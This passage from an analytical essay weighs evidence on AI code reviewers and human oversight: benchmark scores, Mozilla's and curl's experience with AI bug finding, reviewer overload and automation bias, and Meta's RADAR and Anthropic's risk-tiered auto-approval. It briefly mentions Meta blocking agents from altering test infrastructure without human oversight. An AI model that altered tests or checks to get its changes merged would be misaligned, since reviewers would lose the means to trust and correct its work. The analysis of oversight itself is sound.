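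*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests detection more directly, using a benchmark called c-CRAB. The researchers turned 234 comments that people had made on 184 real pull requests into tests, each of which failed on the original code and passed once the problem was fixed. An AI reviewer read the pull request, a separate coding agent revised the code using the reviewer's comments, and the researchers ran the tests. The revised code passed 32.1% of the tests when Claude Code was the reviewer, 24.8% with Devin, 23.1% with PR-Agent and 20.1% with Codex. For 41.5% of the tests, the code passed with at least one of the four reviewers.

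The paper lists human reviewers at 100% because of how the benchmark was built. Every test came from an issue a person had noticed, and the researchers kept only the tests that the coding agent could pass when given that person's comment. Bugs that the human reviewers overlooked are therefore excluded. As a result, c-CRAB measures how often AI tools raise the points that people raised, but it can't measure whether AI tools or people find more issues.

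The scoring is also strict. About 82% of the tests inspect the text or structure of the code rather than run it, and a tool that identifies the right problem but proposes a different remedy can fail. In one example, a person wanted to replace a text field that had a length limit with one that had none. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but failed because it suggested raising the limit instead. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful. The paper appeared in March 2026 and doesn't state which models powered the four reviewers, so the scores are little guide to models released later that year.

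None of these three studies gives a miss rate for security flaws. Together, they strongly suggest that the tools of 2025 and early 2026 missed much of what a human reviewer would have noticed, but that their output was not mostly worthless.

### What the models of 2026 have found in real code

The best evidence of what newer models can do comes from projects that had to fix the bugs those models found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs identified by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations. Mozilla rated 180 of these bugs high severity. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

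Mozilla's engineers had earlier tried finding bugs with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but gave up because of false positives. They credit the improvement since then to better models and to a harness that lets the model run code. The model gets a file and an instruction to find a bug and build a test case that triggers it. If the test case doesn't work, the harness can discard the suspected bug. Engineers remove duplicates, then write and review the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort.

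Two of the bugs that Mozilla disclosed were 15 and 20 years old, and human review and automated testing had missed them. A bug with a high rating isn't necessarily enough to take over a computer by itself, since an attacker usually has to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of defence. Even so, the jump from 22 vulnerabilities to 271 within about two months is large. SC Media (2026) reported that the 22 came from an earlier round with Claude and that Mozilla fixed them that February.

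Mythos produced less dramatic results on curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer says that somebody with access to the model scanned the project's 178,000 lines of code and sent him five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team found that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing.

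However, he thinks that all modern models are now good at finding flaws. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. He thinks later scans find less because the easier bugs have already been fixed. Other reports sent to the project have also improved. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates the shift from worthless AI-written reports to "high quality chaos" to about March 2026.

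The number of published vulnerabilities per Linux kernel release stayed near 500 for several years, then rose to about 1,200 with version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 with version 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* takes these numbers from a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, and points out that the rise comes from finding more flaws rather than from the kernel having more of them. Most of the vulnerabilities are low priority and many are in old or obscure drivers, according to a Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

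Kernel maintainers also have to deal with duplicate and misdirected reports. In a message covered by Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that AI reports had made the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were reporting the same bugs. According to the project's documentation, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs, reported by people who don't know which attacks the kernel is meant to withstand.

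### Searching a code base and judging one change

A model found 271 bugs in Firefox, but that doesn't show it can safely approve a pull request. In a bug search, every real bug found is a success, and nobody expects the list to be complete. A reviewer that decides whether a change may merge has to be right about that particular change, and a single missed vulnerability can be enough for an attacker.

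The search also has more time and more ways to check its findings. Mozilla ran many copies of its harness in parallel, each working on one file. In another post, Cloudflare describes an audit of a whole repository. Three agents first map the architecture, then one "hunter" agent for each class of attack tries to break the code rather than review it, and other agents try to disprove the hunters' reports. A security agent with a five-minute limit can't do all that for every pull request.

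Reviewing one change has some advantages, because there is less code to read, the description explains what the author wanted, and the author can answer questions. Mozilla expects scanning changes as they arrive to work at least as well as scanning files, but this is an informed guess, since the scanning was still only planned when Mozilla wrote about it. At curl, AI reviewers already read pull requests alongside people. The lead developer thinks this has improved the merged code, though he says the project still merges bugs.

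The bugs AI found in Firefox had all got past the people who first read the code, so AI can catch flaws that human reviewers miss. But these finds don't show how many flaws the model missed in the code it read. In curl's case, security researchers were sending the lead developer reports of further suspected problems while he was drafting his post about the Mythos scan.

Attackers may also find and exploit missed flaws sooner than they used to, because they can search the same code. TechSpot (2026) credits GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, so models that their makers restrict aren't the only ones that can do this. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative number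 presumably means that attacks now tend to start before a fix is out.

### Flaws that depend on who may do what

AI searches are good at finding memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space it should use. When a test case triggers one, a checking tool reports it, leaving little doubt that the error is real. A missing permission check, like the one on the reset page, triggers no such report, and only someone who knows the rule can tell that something is wrong. The same goes for flaws in business logic, where the code runs as written but lets a customer do something the business never meant to allow, like the negative holiday request in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

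Some of these rules are common knowledge. Any competent reviewer, human or AI, can work out that a reset token should work only on the account it was issued for. An agent could confirm a violation by requesting a token for one account and using it on another. Other rules are specific to one company. A model can't infer from general knowledge whether a regional manager may read salaries in another region, and if the code has never enforced the rule, the repository may not contain any evidence of it.

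AI reviewers seem to struggle with local knowledge. The three false positives in curl were shortcomings already disclosed in the project's documentation, which the model mistook for vulnerabilities. On c-CRAB, the tools scored poorly on comments about design and documentation, which often depend on a project's own conventions. Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly struggle with architecture, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on the exact timing of events. The weakness with other systems could matter a good deal in security review, because a permission check often sits in a different service from the page it protects.

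These results don't measure how often models miss permission flaws in particular, because c-CRAB has a single category for security, and neither Mozilla nor curl reports how many permission flaws a model failed to find. Newer models can find some difficult flaws. Mozilla's published examples include bugs that depend on precise timing, and one in which a compromised part of the browser could pass an image to a more privileged part for decoding. Mozilla notes that finding the image bug took reasoning about which inputs to trust, which is difficult to automate. Missing authorisation therefore shouldn't be treated as something AI can't find, but it isn't known whether the latest models still miss it more often than other flaws.

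A team can help the reviewer by writing down its rules. Anthropic's product reads a file of review instructions, and the sample instructions in its manual include always checking that database queries return only the requesting customer's data. A line about reset tokens would make the product more likely to catch the faulty page. Someone still has to think of the danger first, which the engineer in the example didn't do, but once the line is written, the reviewer applies it to every later change.

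## Human in the loop: when every change needs a person's approval

If every change needs a person's approval, the faulty password-reset page can't reach customers until somebody agrees to merge it, even if the AI reviewer misses the flaw, crashes or never runs. When nobody is available to approve a change, it waits instead of going through unnoticed, as it can when an automatic review doesn't run. For code that protects customers' accounts, that delay usually does less harm than a break-in would.

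### The case for a second reader

Supporters of mandatory approval need only show that people find some of the security flaws that AI misses, even if people find fewer flaws overall. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of security flaws. In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people who received only an instruction to look for such flaws missed 46%. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both miss about 14% of the flaws (0.30 × 0.46). The person still catches more than half of the flaws that the AI misses, despite being the weaker reviewer.

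Approval may also matter more now that engineers write less of the code themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional engineers, found that they increasingly think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but none produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure. An author who believes the code is safe has no reason to ask a colleague for a security review, so requiring approval for every change has an advantage over relying on authors to ask. The same result weakens the case for approval, because the approving colleague may well have the same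 gaps in knowledge.

The 14% figure depends on the person having time to read each change and searching the code as thoroughly as someone who hasn't seen an AI review. Coding agents make that time harder to find, and seeing an AI review may make the person search less thoroughly.

### How waiting time grows as a team nears its limit

A simple formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the pressure:

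W = 1/(μ − λ)

W is the average time, in days, from a change's arrival to the end of its review. On average, the team can review μ (mu) changes a day, and λ (lambda) changes arrive each day. The formula works only when λ is smaller than μ.

If a team can review 32 changes a day and 24 arrive, W is 1/8 of a day, so a change takes an average of one hour in an eight-hour day. If 30 arrive, W is 1/2 of a day, and the average rises to four hours. A 25% increase in arrivals quadruples the delay because the delay depends on the team's spare capacity, which falls from eight changes a day to two.

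At 48 arrivals a day, changes come in faster than the team can review them, so the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 16 changes a day and reaches 80 after a five-day week, which is two and a half days of work. Cutting the reading time per change by a third would raise capacity to 48 a day, which would stop the steady growth but leave no slack. Bringing the average back to half a day would require a 36% cut in reading time, and bringing it back to an eighth of a day would require 43%.

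The formula treats the team as one reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival. It also assumes that changes arrive at random and that reading times vary randomly around a fixed average. In practice, changes come in bursts, urgent ones are reviewed first, and several people read at once. If four people can each review eight changes a day, one reading takes an eighth of a day, so the total time is longer than the formula gives. However, the total time also rises steeply near full capacity in more realistic models.

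The least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers keep reading at the same speed. They can read faster whenever they like, and others may not notice. Everyone can see a queue of 80 changes, but a two-minute approval looks the same in the records as a careful one that raised no objections.

Supporters of mandatory approval can reply that the team should move people from writing code to reviewing it, since agents now do much of the writing, or should limit how many changes the agents submit. Either would work in the formula. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners who have spent more of their day on review often dislike it. The researchers collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then built a map of causes and effects largely by hand.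 In this map, a heavier load makes people review less deeply. It also makes them spend more of their time reviewing, which lowers their motivation and makes their reviews shallower still. According to one of the documents, an engineer who has to review 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint (a work period of a few weeks) will be "skimming, not reading".

Agarwal and colleagues present the map as a theory for others to test. It records what practitioners believe, and people who write about code review online may be more enthusiastic or more frustrated than most. Some of the documents also come from companies with a product to sell.

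### What one company did when its output doubled

A Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows how a mid-sized software company responded to this kind of pressure. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

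| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

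Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. He et al. attribute an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to AI use, since other things also changed at the company over the same months. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

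Waiting times followed the same pattern. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten pull requests were finished, counting from the author's first saved edit. For pull requests that received written human comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them were merged without human review. Late in the study, the company began to let an AI review and automatic approval replace the human reviewer for some changes, so not every change had a human in the loop. That may have been true from the start, when 11% of changes had no recorded human review.

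The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. In the week or two after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

An opponent of mandatory approval can fairly point out that human review decreased a great deal at this company and nothing visibly broke. But a latent flaw like the one in the reset page causes no revert or quick bug fix, so these measures would look the same whether or not the missing human comments had been catching security flaws. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they note that their measures miss incidents and many defects. Silent approvals are also hard to interpret, because some of those reviewers may have read every line and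 found nothing to object to.

The company had unusually good conditions for AI, with no spending limits on tools and many new repositories, so other companies may not double their output. But even a modest rise is enough to cause the queueing problem if reviewers are already busy. AI-written changes may also take more of a reviewer's time. He and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, these changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month.

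### Whether people search beyond what the AI found

Even an unhurried reviewer may search less once an AI reviewer has reported. Automation bias may lead an engineer to accept a wrong finding, or to overlook a flaw because the AI did not report it. The second is the danger with the reset page, where the AI reviewer reports no problems and the engineer takes that as evidence that there are none. Psychologists also describe anchoring, in which the first information a person receives pulls their later judgment towards it. A list of AI findings could anchor the engineer by drawing their attention to certain lines and away from the rest.

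Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in small programs, such as a stopwatch and a noughts-and-crosses game. The problems ranged from duplicated code to logic errors. One made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions: working alone, starting from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), or starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that last review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

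Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also reported a median of 50%, but the review already contained 42% on average, so they added very little of their own. If they had searched as well as the unaided group, and the problems ChatGPT missed had been no harder for people to find than the rest, they should have reached about 71% (the 42% they received, plus half of the other 58%).

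Anchoring probably explains only part of this gap. ChatGPT may have found mostly easy problems that people would have found anyway, in which case even a thorough search would fall short of 71%. But the places where developers commented also suggest anchoring. Those working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 and mostly stayed near the lines it had marked. The second group kept 89% of ChatGPT's findings on average and filed longer reviews, but the extra findings were mostly minor.

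Developers who received the complete list typically reported all of the planted problems. Deferring to the AI did no harm when it was right about everything, but the developers added nothing to its review. They also added little when the review was incomplete, which is when a second reader could help most. They didn't save time in either case, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

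The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. GPT-4 is also far less capable than the models of 2026, and the planted problems were about general quality rather than security. A better AI reviewer would leave fewer flaws for people to find, but it might also make them less inclined to look, because they would rarely find one it had missed.

People don't always defer, however. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which an AI system turned reviewers' comments into proposed code. Reviewers who could see these proposals took longer, apparently because they felt responsible for checking each one. They may have been more careful because a block of new code is an obvious thing to check. When an AI reviewer reports no problems, the person has no such block to check and must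 decide where to start.

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures how many security flaws people find in a change with and without an AI's review. The closest evidence is about people writing or repairing code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises a study by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to recommend MD5, the same weak algorithm that Braz and colleagues planted. Warnings did not overcome people's reliance on it. *Helpful or Harmful?* also cites Perry and colleagues, whose 47 participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Other experiments it summarises found only marginal differences, or better results with AI on one of the tasks, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the task and the tool.

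Research outside programming also gives reason for caution. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. These experiments used older systems, but the pattern is a problem for mandatory approval because AI reviewers keep improving and people presumably don't improve as fast.

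The rule for combining the two verdicts also matters. A person with the final say can make the review less accurate by overruling correct advice, as a Cloudflare engineer could by typing "break glass" when the AI has flagged a real flaw. If both the AI reviewer and the person must approve a change, the person can only reduce the number of flaws that get through. Requiring both approvals adds delay and false alarms, though, and doesn't make the person search any harder.

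### Who reviews agent-written changes in practice

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories and found no recorded human review for 84% of them. Of the full set, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review of any kind, and only AI agents had reviewed another 7,625 (23%). People reviewed the other 5,350, without agents in 1,316 cases and alongside them in 4,034. The paper's text misprints this last group as 40% of reviewed pull requests; the counts in its table give 31%.

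Duma and colleagues counted the 84% of agent-written pull requests that had no comments as unreviewed, but they warn that maintainers may have inspected some of them without leaving a trace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a person approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, so a count of comments would have missed most of the human review there. The 84% is also a share of pull requests, not of merged code.

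AI authorship doesn't seem to explain the low rate of human participation either. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories, and people visibly took part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by humans. But about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A person who gives such an instruction has looked at the pull request, but may not have judged the code.

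Agarwal and colleagues found a more encouraging trend in their own GitHub data. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. But the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. For security, it is better to count them as the author, because the person who asked for the reset page is likely to test only what they asked for.

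Human reviewers can also pay less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. It divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first stage and 42.4% in the last. Many reviews end in comments without a verdict, which keeps both rates low. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second.

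Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains these results: people who keep approving harmless changes gradually stop inspecting them. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Agent-written changes didn't get smaller either. The drop in comments matters most to their argument, because they think reviewers who had merely learned that agents were reliable would have inspected the code as carefully as before.

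But Yu and colleagues measured reviewers' comments, not how carefully they read the code. A reviewer who reads just as carefully will write fewer comments if the code has fewer problems, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Reviewers might also have become better at instructing the agents, which would make approval rise with personal experience even if nobody reviewed less carefully. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give experienced and new reviewers the same flawed changes and count how many flaws each group missed.

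Agarwal and colleagues say their trend is the opposite of the one in Yu's study, but both could be right. More changes may get a human reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. The periods also differ, since Yu's data end around the time the share of changes without human review began to fall in Agarwal's. A team that tracks only the share of changes with human approval would see steady progress in either case.

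### Ways to make approval more than a formality

The remedy with the best evidence is to tell the approver to look for security flaws. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, that instruction raised detection from 12% to 54%. A team could easily print it above the approve button. However, the participants had no AI review, and each saw only one change. Approvers who see that line 30 times a day may soon stop noticing it. The 44 developers in the Copilot study also knew that security mattered, but only a few explicitly considered it while working with the assistant.

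To reduce anchoring, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. The approver would then choose where to look without knowing what the AI had marked, so their mistakes should be closer to unrelated, as the 14% calculation assumed. No one seems to have tested whether people catch more security flaws this way. Meta's trial suggests that the arrangement is practical, because the slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the AI's proposals to authors and collapsed them for reviewers. A team may not lose any time saving either, since starting from an AI's review saved no time in Tufano's experiment.

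This remedy is harder to apply when the author fixes the AI's findings before anyone else reviews the change, as on the Claude Code team. The approver then sees clean code and knows that it has passed an AI review. A team could hide the result of that review too, but approvers would still know that changes normally pass an AI review before reaching them.

Some teams might instead show the approver more, by having the AI reviewer explain why it considers a change safe, but this could backfire. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers asked people to judge whether an AI's answers were correct, and measured false trust, the share of answers that people accepted as correct but that were wrong. People accepted more answers when they could see the AI's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. The questions weren't about code, and there were only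 25 people in each condition. Still, a fluent paragraph about how the server verifies the reset token could easily reassure an engineer who would otherwise have checked. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers published in October, leaves the question of which kinds of evidence do help to future research, and lists test logs, records of the agent's reasoning and AI-to-AI review as candidates.

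Smaller changes are easier to read, and teams asked for them long before AI. Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers' comments were less often useful on changes that touched many files. But the code in Braz and colleagues' experiments was only 140 to 160 lines long, and most people without a security instruction still missed the less obvious flaws. Splitting a change can even hide a missing check. If one pull request adds the new reset page and another alters how the server handles tokens, each may look complete alone, and an approver who reads only one is less likely to notice that nothing compares the token with the address. Small changes help most when each contains everything a reader needs to judge it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median change was getting larger.

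Nobody knows how well the approvers are doing, but a team could measure this by planting test flaws. It would add a known flaw to an occasional change, record whether the approver notices, tell them the answer, and remove the flaw before anything merges. A similar method reduced misses in visual search, but nobody seems to have tested it in code review, so we can only guess whether it would make approvers more attentive.

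The benefit to measurement is more certain. Suppose the team that reviews 32 changes a day plants 40 flaws over three months, which adds about 2% to its reading. If approvers catch 20, their detection rate is about 50%, give or take roughly 15 percentage points. This estimate is crude, but it's more than most teams know now. The planted flaws should be ones that the AI reviewer has failed to report, because the team needs to know whether its people catch what the AI misses. If approvers catch almost none of those, mandatory approval is delaying changes and adding little detection.

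Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by the same person, and showing people how their own approval rate has changed over time. These ideas are untested too. Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers make more useful comments on code they know, so rotating reviewers to keep them alert may make them less likely to notice a missing check. A team could limit this by rotating among a few people who all know the login code.

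Most of these remedies take time, which the team with 48 changes a day doesn't have. An approver who reads each change before seeing the AI's verdict and thinks about how an attacker might misuse it will probably not review 32 a day. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues disagree about whether formal approval rules slow teams down, and the researchers suggest that it depends on how much the rules cover. A rule that covers every change adds delay, while one that covers only important changes can reduce it. In the queueing example, if half of the 48 changes could merge without a person, 24 would remain and the average time would return to an eighth of a day. The other 24 would depend on automatic checks and whoever was watching them.

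## Human on the loop: automatic approval by risk, with people watching

A team that wants to merge 24 of its 48 daily changes without a person's approval has to choose which 24. Companies that have described their methods choose by risk. Software estimates how likely each change is to cause trouble, approves the safest ones and sends the rest to people. Engineers then watch the merged changes, and the team can loosen or tighten the approval rules depending on how many cause trouble.

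Sorting changes by risk puts a human on the loop for those that merge automatically and in the loop for the rest. It also adds a new way to fail, because the software can sort a change wrongly. If it rates the change to the password-reset page as low risk and the AI reviewer misses the flaw, no person gets a chance to find it before the merge.

Smaller companies can use this design too. Ryan's *Human-on-the-Loop* describes a system at airCloset that handles 769 pull requests a month. One AI reviews a change, another makes the fixes, and the change merges automatically once it passes the team's rules. The most detailed public account comes from Meta.

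### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the company wanted such a system because reviewers were falling behind. Within a year, significant lines per change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

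Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) first checks who or what wrote a change. Some of Meta's bots apply a fixed transformation, such as reorganising the import statements in every file, without using a language model. Once Meta has vetted the transformation, RADAR can accept all the resulting changes without an AI review. A language model's output can vary each time, so RADAR examines each model-written change individually.

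Many of them come from RACER, an agent that works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. A runbook's changes can merge automatically only if, over the previous 60 days, it has caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged a minimum number of changes. Meta also sets a daily cap for each runbook, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes, and permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also bars runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure without human oversight.

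When a person wrote the change, RADAR checks the author instead. The author must have a suitable role or a recent history of contributions, and must belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to problems.

RADAR then excludes from automatic approval any changes to open-source code, to code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley (a US law on financial reporting), or to code for which another rule already requires extra review. For changes by people, it also has lists of phrases and file types that rule out automatic approval.

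The remaining changes need a low enough Diff Risk Score, which is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely a change is to have a bad outcome, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile, so P5 admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, and P50 the lower half.

| Source of the change | Usual threshold | Number per 1,000 changes with a low enough score |
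|---|---|---|
| A person | P5 | 50 |
| An AI agent or bot that isn't on the approved list | P20 | 200 |
| A runbook on the approved list, with a good record | P50 | 500 |

People face the strictest threshold because a person's next change could do anything, while an approved runbook repeats one narrow task and Meta can check how that task has gone before.

A percentile also ranks changes against each other rather than setting a fixed limit on risk. If Meta keeps recalculating the ranking as new changes arrive, P50 will always admit half of them, even if agents' changes become riskier overall. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its limit for bots so far that the score effectively no longer stops their changes.

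RADAR then uses a language model to check whether each part of the change falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as formatting, new tests or extra logging. The model also looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors, exposed secrets, SQL injection or ways around a login. RADAR accepts the change only if every part falls into a safe category, the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and it finds no signs of risk. Otherwise, the change goes to a person.

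These conditions are strict, but they depend on the model detecting dangerous changes. Extra logging is on the safe list, yet one of the flaws that Braz and colleagues planted was a log line that recorded users' passwords. RADAR's model would have to identify that line as an exposed secret. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is wrong when it gives a confidence score of 8, so the score doesn't show how reliably it does this.

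Finally, the change must pass ordinary automatic checks, such as builds and tests. A bot's change then waits for a set time, during which a person can reject it. A human author can merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, no colleague needs to review it.

The waiting period gives people a veto, which is what "on the loop" meant in the weapons debate. But on its busiest days, RADAR reviewed about 25,000 changes, or 17 a minute around the clock. Nobody can judge each change at that rate, so the veto is useful only if particular people are responsible for particular changes. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the waiting period usually lasts or how often anyone has used the veto.

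### How much of RADAR's safety record comes from selection

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues, who all work at Meta, report that the landed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

The statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation for either gap, but they can't show how much of each gap comes from good reviewing and how much from the choice of changes. RADAR handles changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, because it excludes sensitive code, favors changes with low risk scores and blocks runbooks with a bad record. The comparison group contains the difficult changes that RADAR isn't allowed to approve.

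An example in the paper shows roughly how large this effect could be. Adams and colleagues say the risk score might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of the ones that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would contain the remaining 40%, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (60/10 divided by 40/90). The score alone could produce a gap of more than tenfold, and RADAR's exclusions and stricter thresholds would probably widen it. The AI review may still have prevented incidents, but it could have contributed much less than readers might infer from "one fiftieth".

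A fairer test would compare similar changes. Meta could take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and count the incidents in each half. Adams and colleagues didn't assign changes at random, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could have influenced the results. They also warn that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, that some reverts are only precautions, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a problem.

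It is also unclear how many of the changes counted in these rates were merged. The paper divides reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR landed only 62% of them. If the rest never merged, nobody could have reverted them, and including them lowers the rates. In that extreme case, the revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the rate elsewhere, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. Incidents would still be rare, but the advantage in reverts would be considerably smaller.

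Adams and colleagues also conclude that Meta loosened the threshold from P25 to P50 without making automatic approval less safe. The paper doesn't give enough information to check this. It reports that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after the threshold changed, but gives no earlier figure. Its revert and incident rates cover all 535,290 changes, so they combine the periods before and after the change.

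The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. If human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70%. If they took 330% longer, it was about 77%. The paper doesn't give the two medians, so readers can't tell which it was. It also reports that changes spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review. Selection may affect this figure too, since simple changes probably get through human review faster than complicated ones.

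Some evidence in RADAR's favour doesn't depend on the comparison with other changes. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and, according to a footnote whose wording is unclear, seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. They were judging in hindsight, and their company built the system. Still, Meta had merged more than 300,000 automatically approved changes, and it would probably have noticed if large numbers of them had soon broken something. The record is therefore fairly good evidence about ordinary faults in routine changes.

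The main benefit that supporters of this design expect is that reviewers will use the time they save to read risky changes more carefully. RADAR is weaker evidence for this benefit, because Adams and colleagues hope for it but don't measure whether reviews of the remaining changes improved.

### The Claude Code team's three tiers

Volume has risen even more steeply at Anthropic. In its main repository, the number of changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Wang. In the separate Claude Code repository, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September.

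On that team, a program called a classifier reads each change and assigns it to a risk tier. @IT lists the tiers.

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use only, additions behind a flag | None, if the automatic reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | One |
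| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger a review by another person even when the tier doesn't require one, and some parts of the code always need a person. An open finding from the bug review or the security review blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for leaving the code as it is. Someone could therefore clear a correct warning with a bad reason, and in the low tier no second person has to see that reason.

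The password-reset page would be hard to assign to a risk tier. It is new and could sit behind a feature flag, which suggests the low tier, but it also changes the conditions for taking over an account. If the first classifier gave too much weight to the flag, the second would have to detect the risk. A flag also protects customers only until somebody turns the feature on, and that person may not have read the code, which nobody had to read when it merged.

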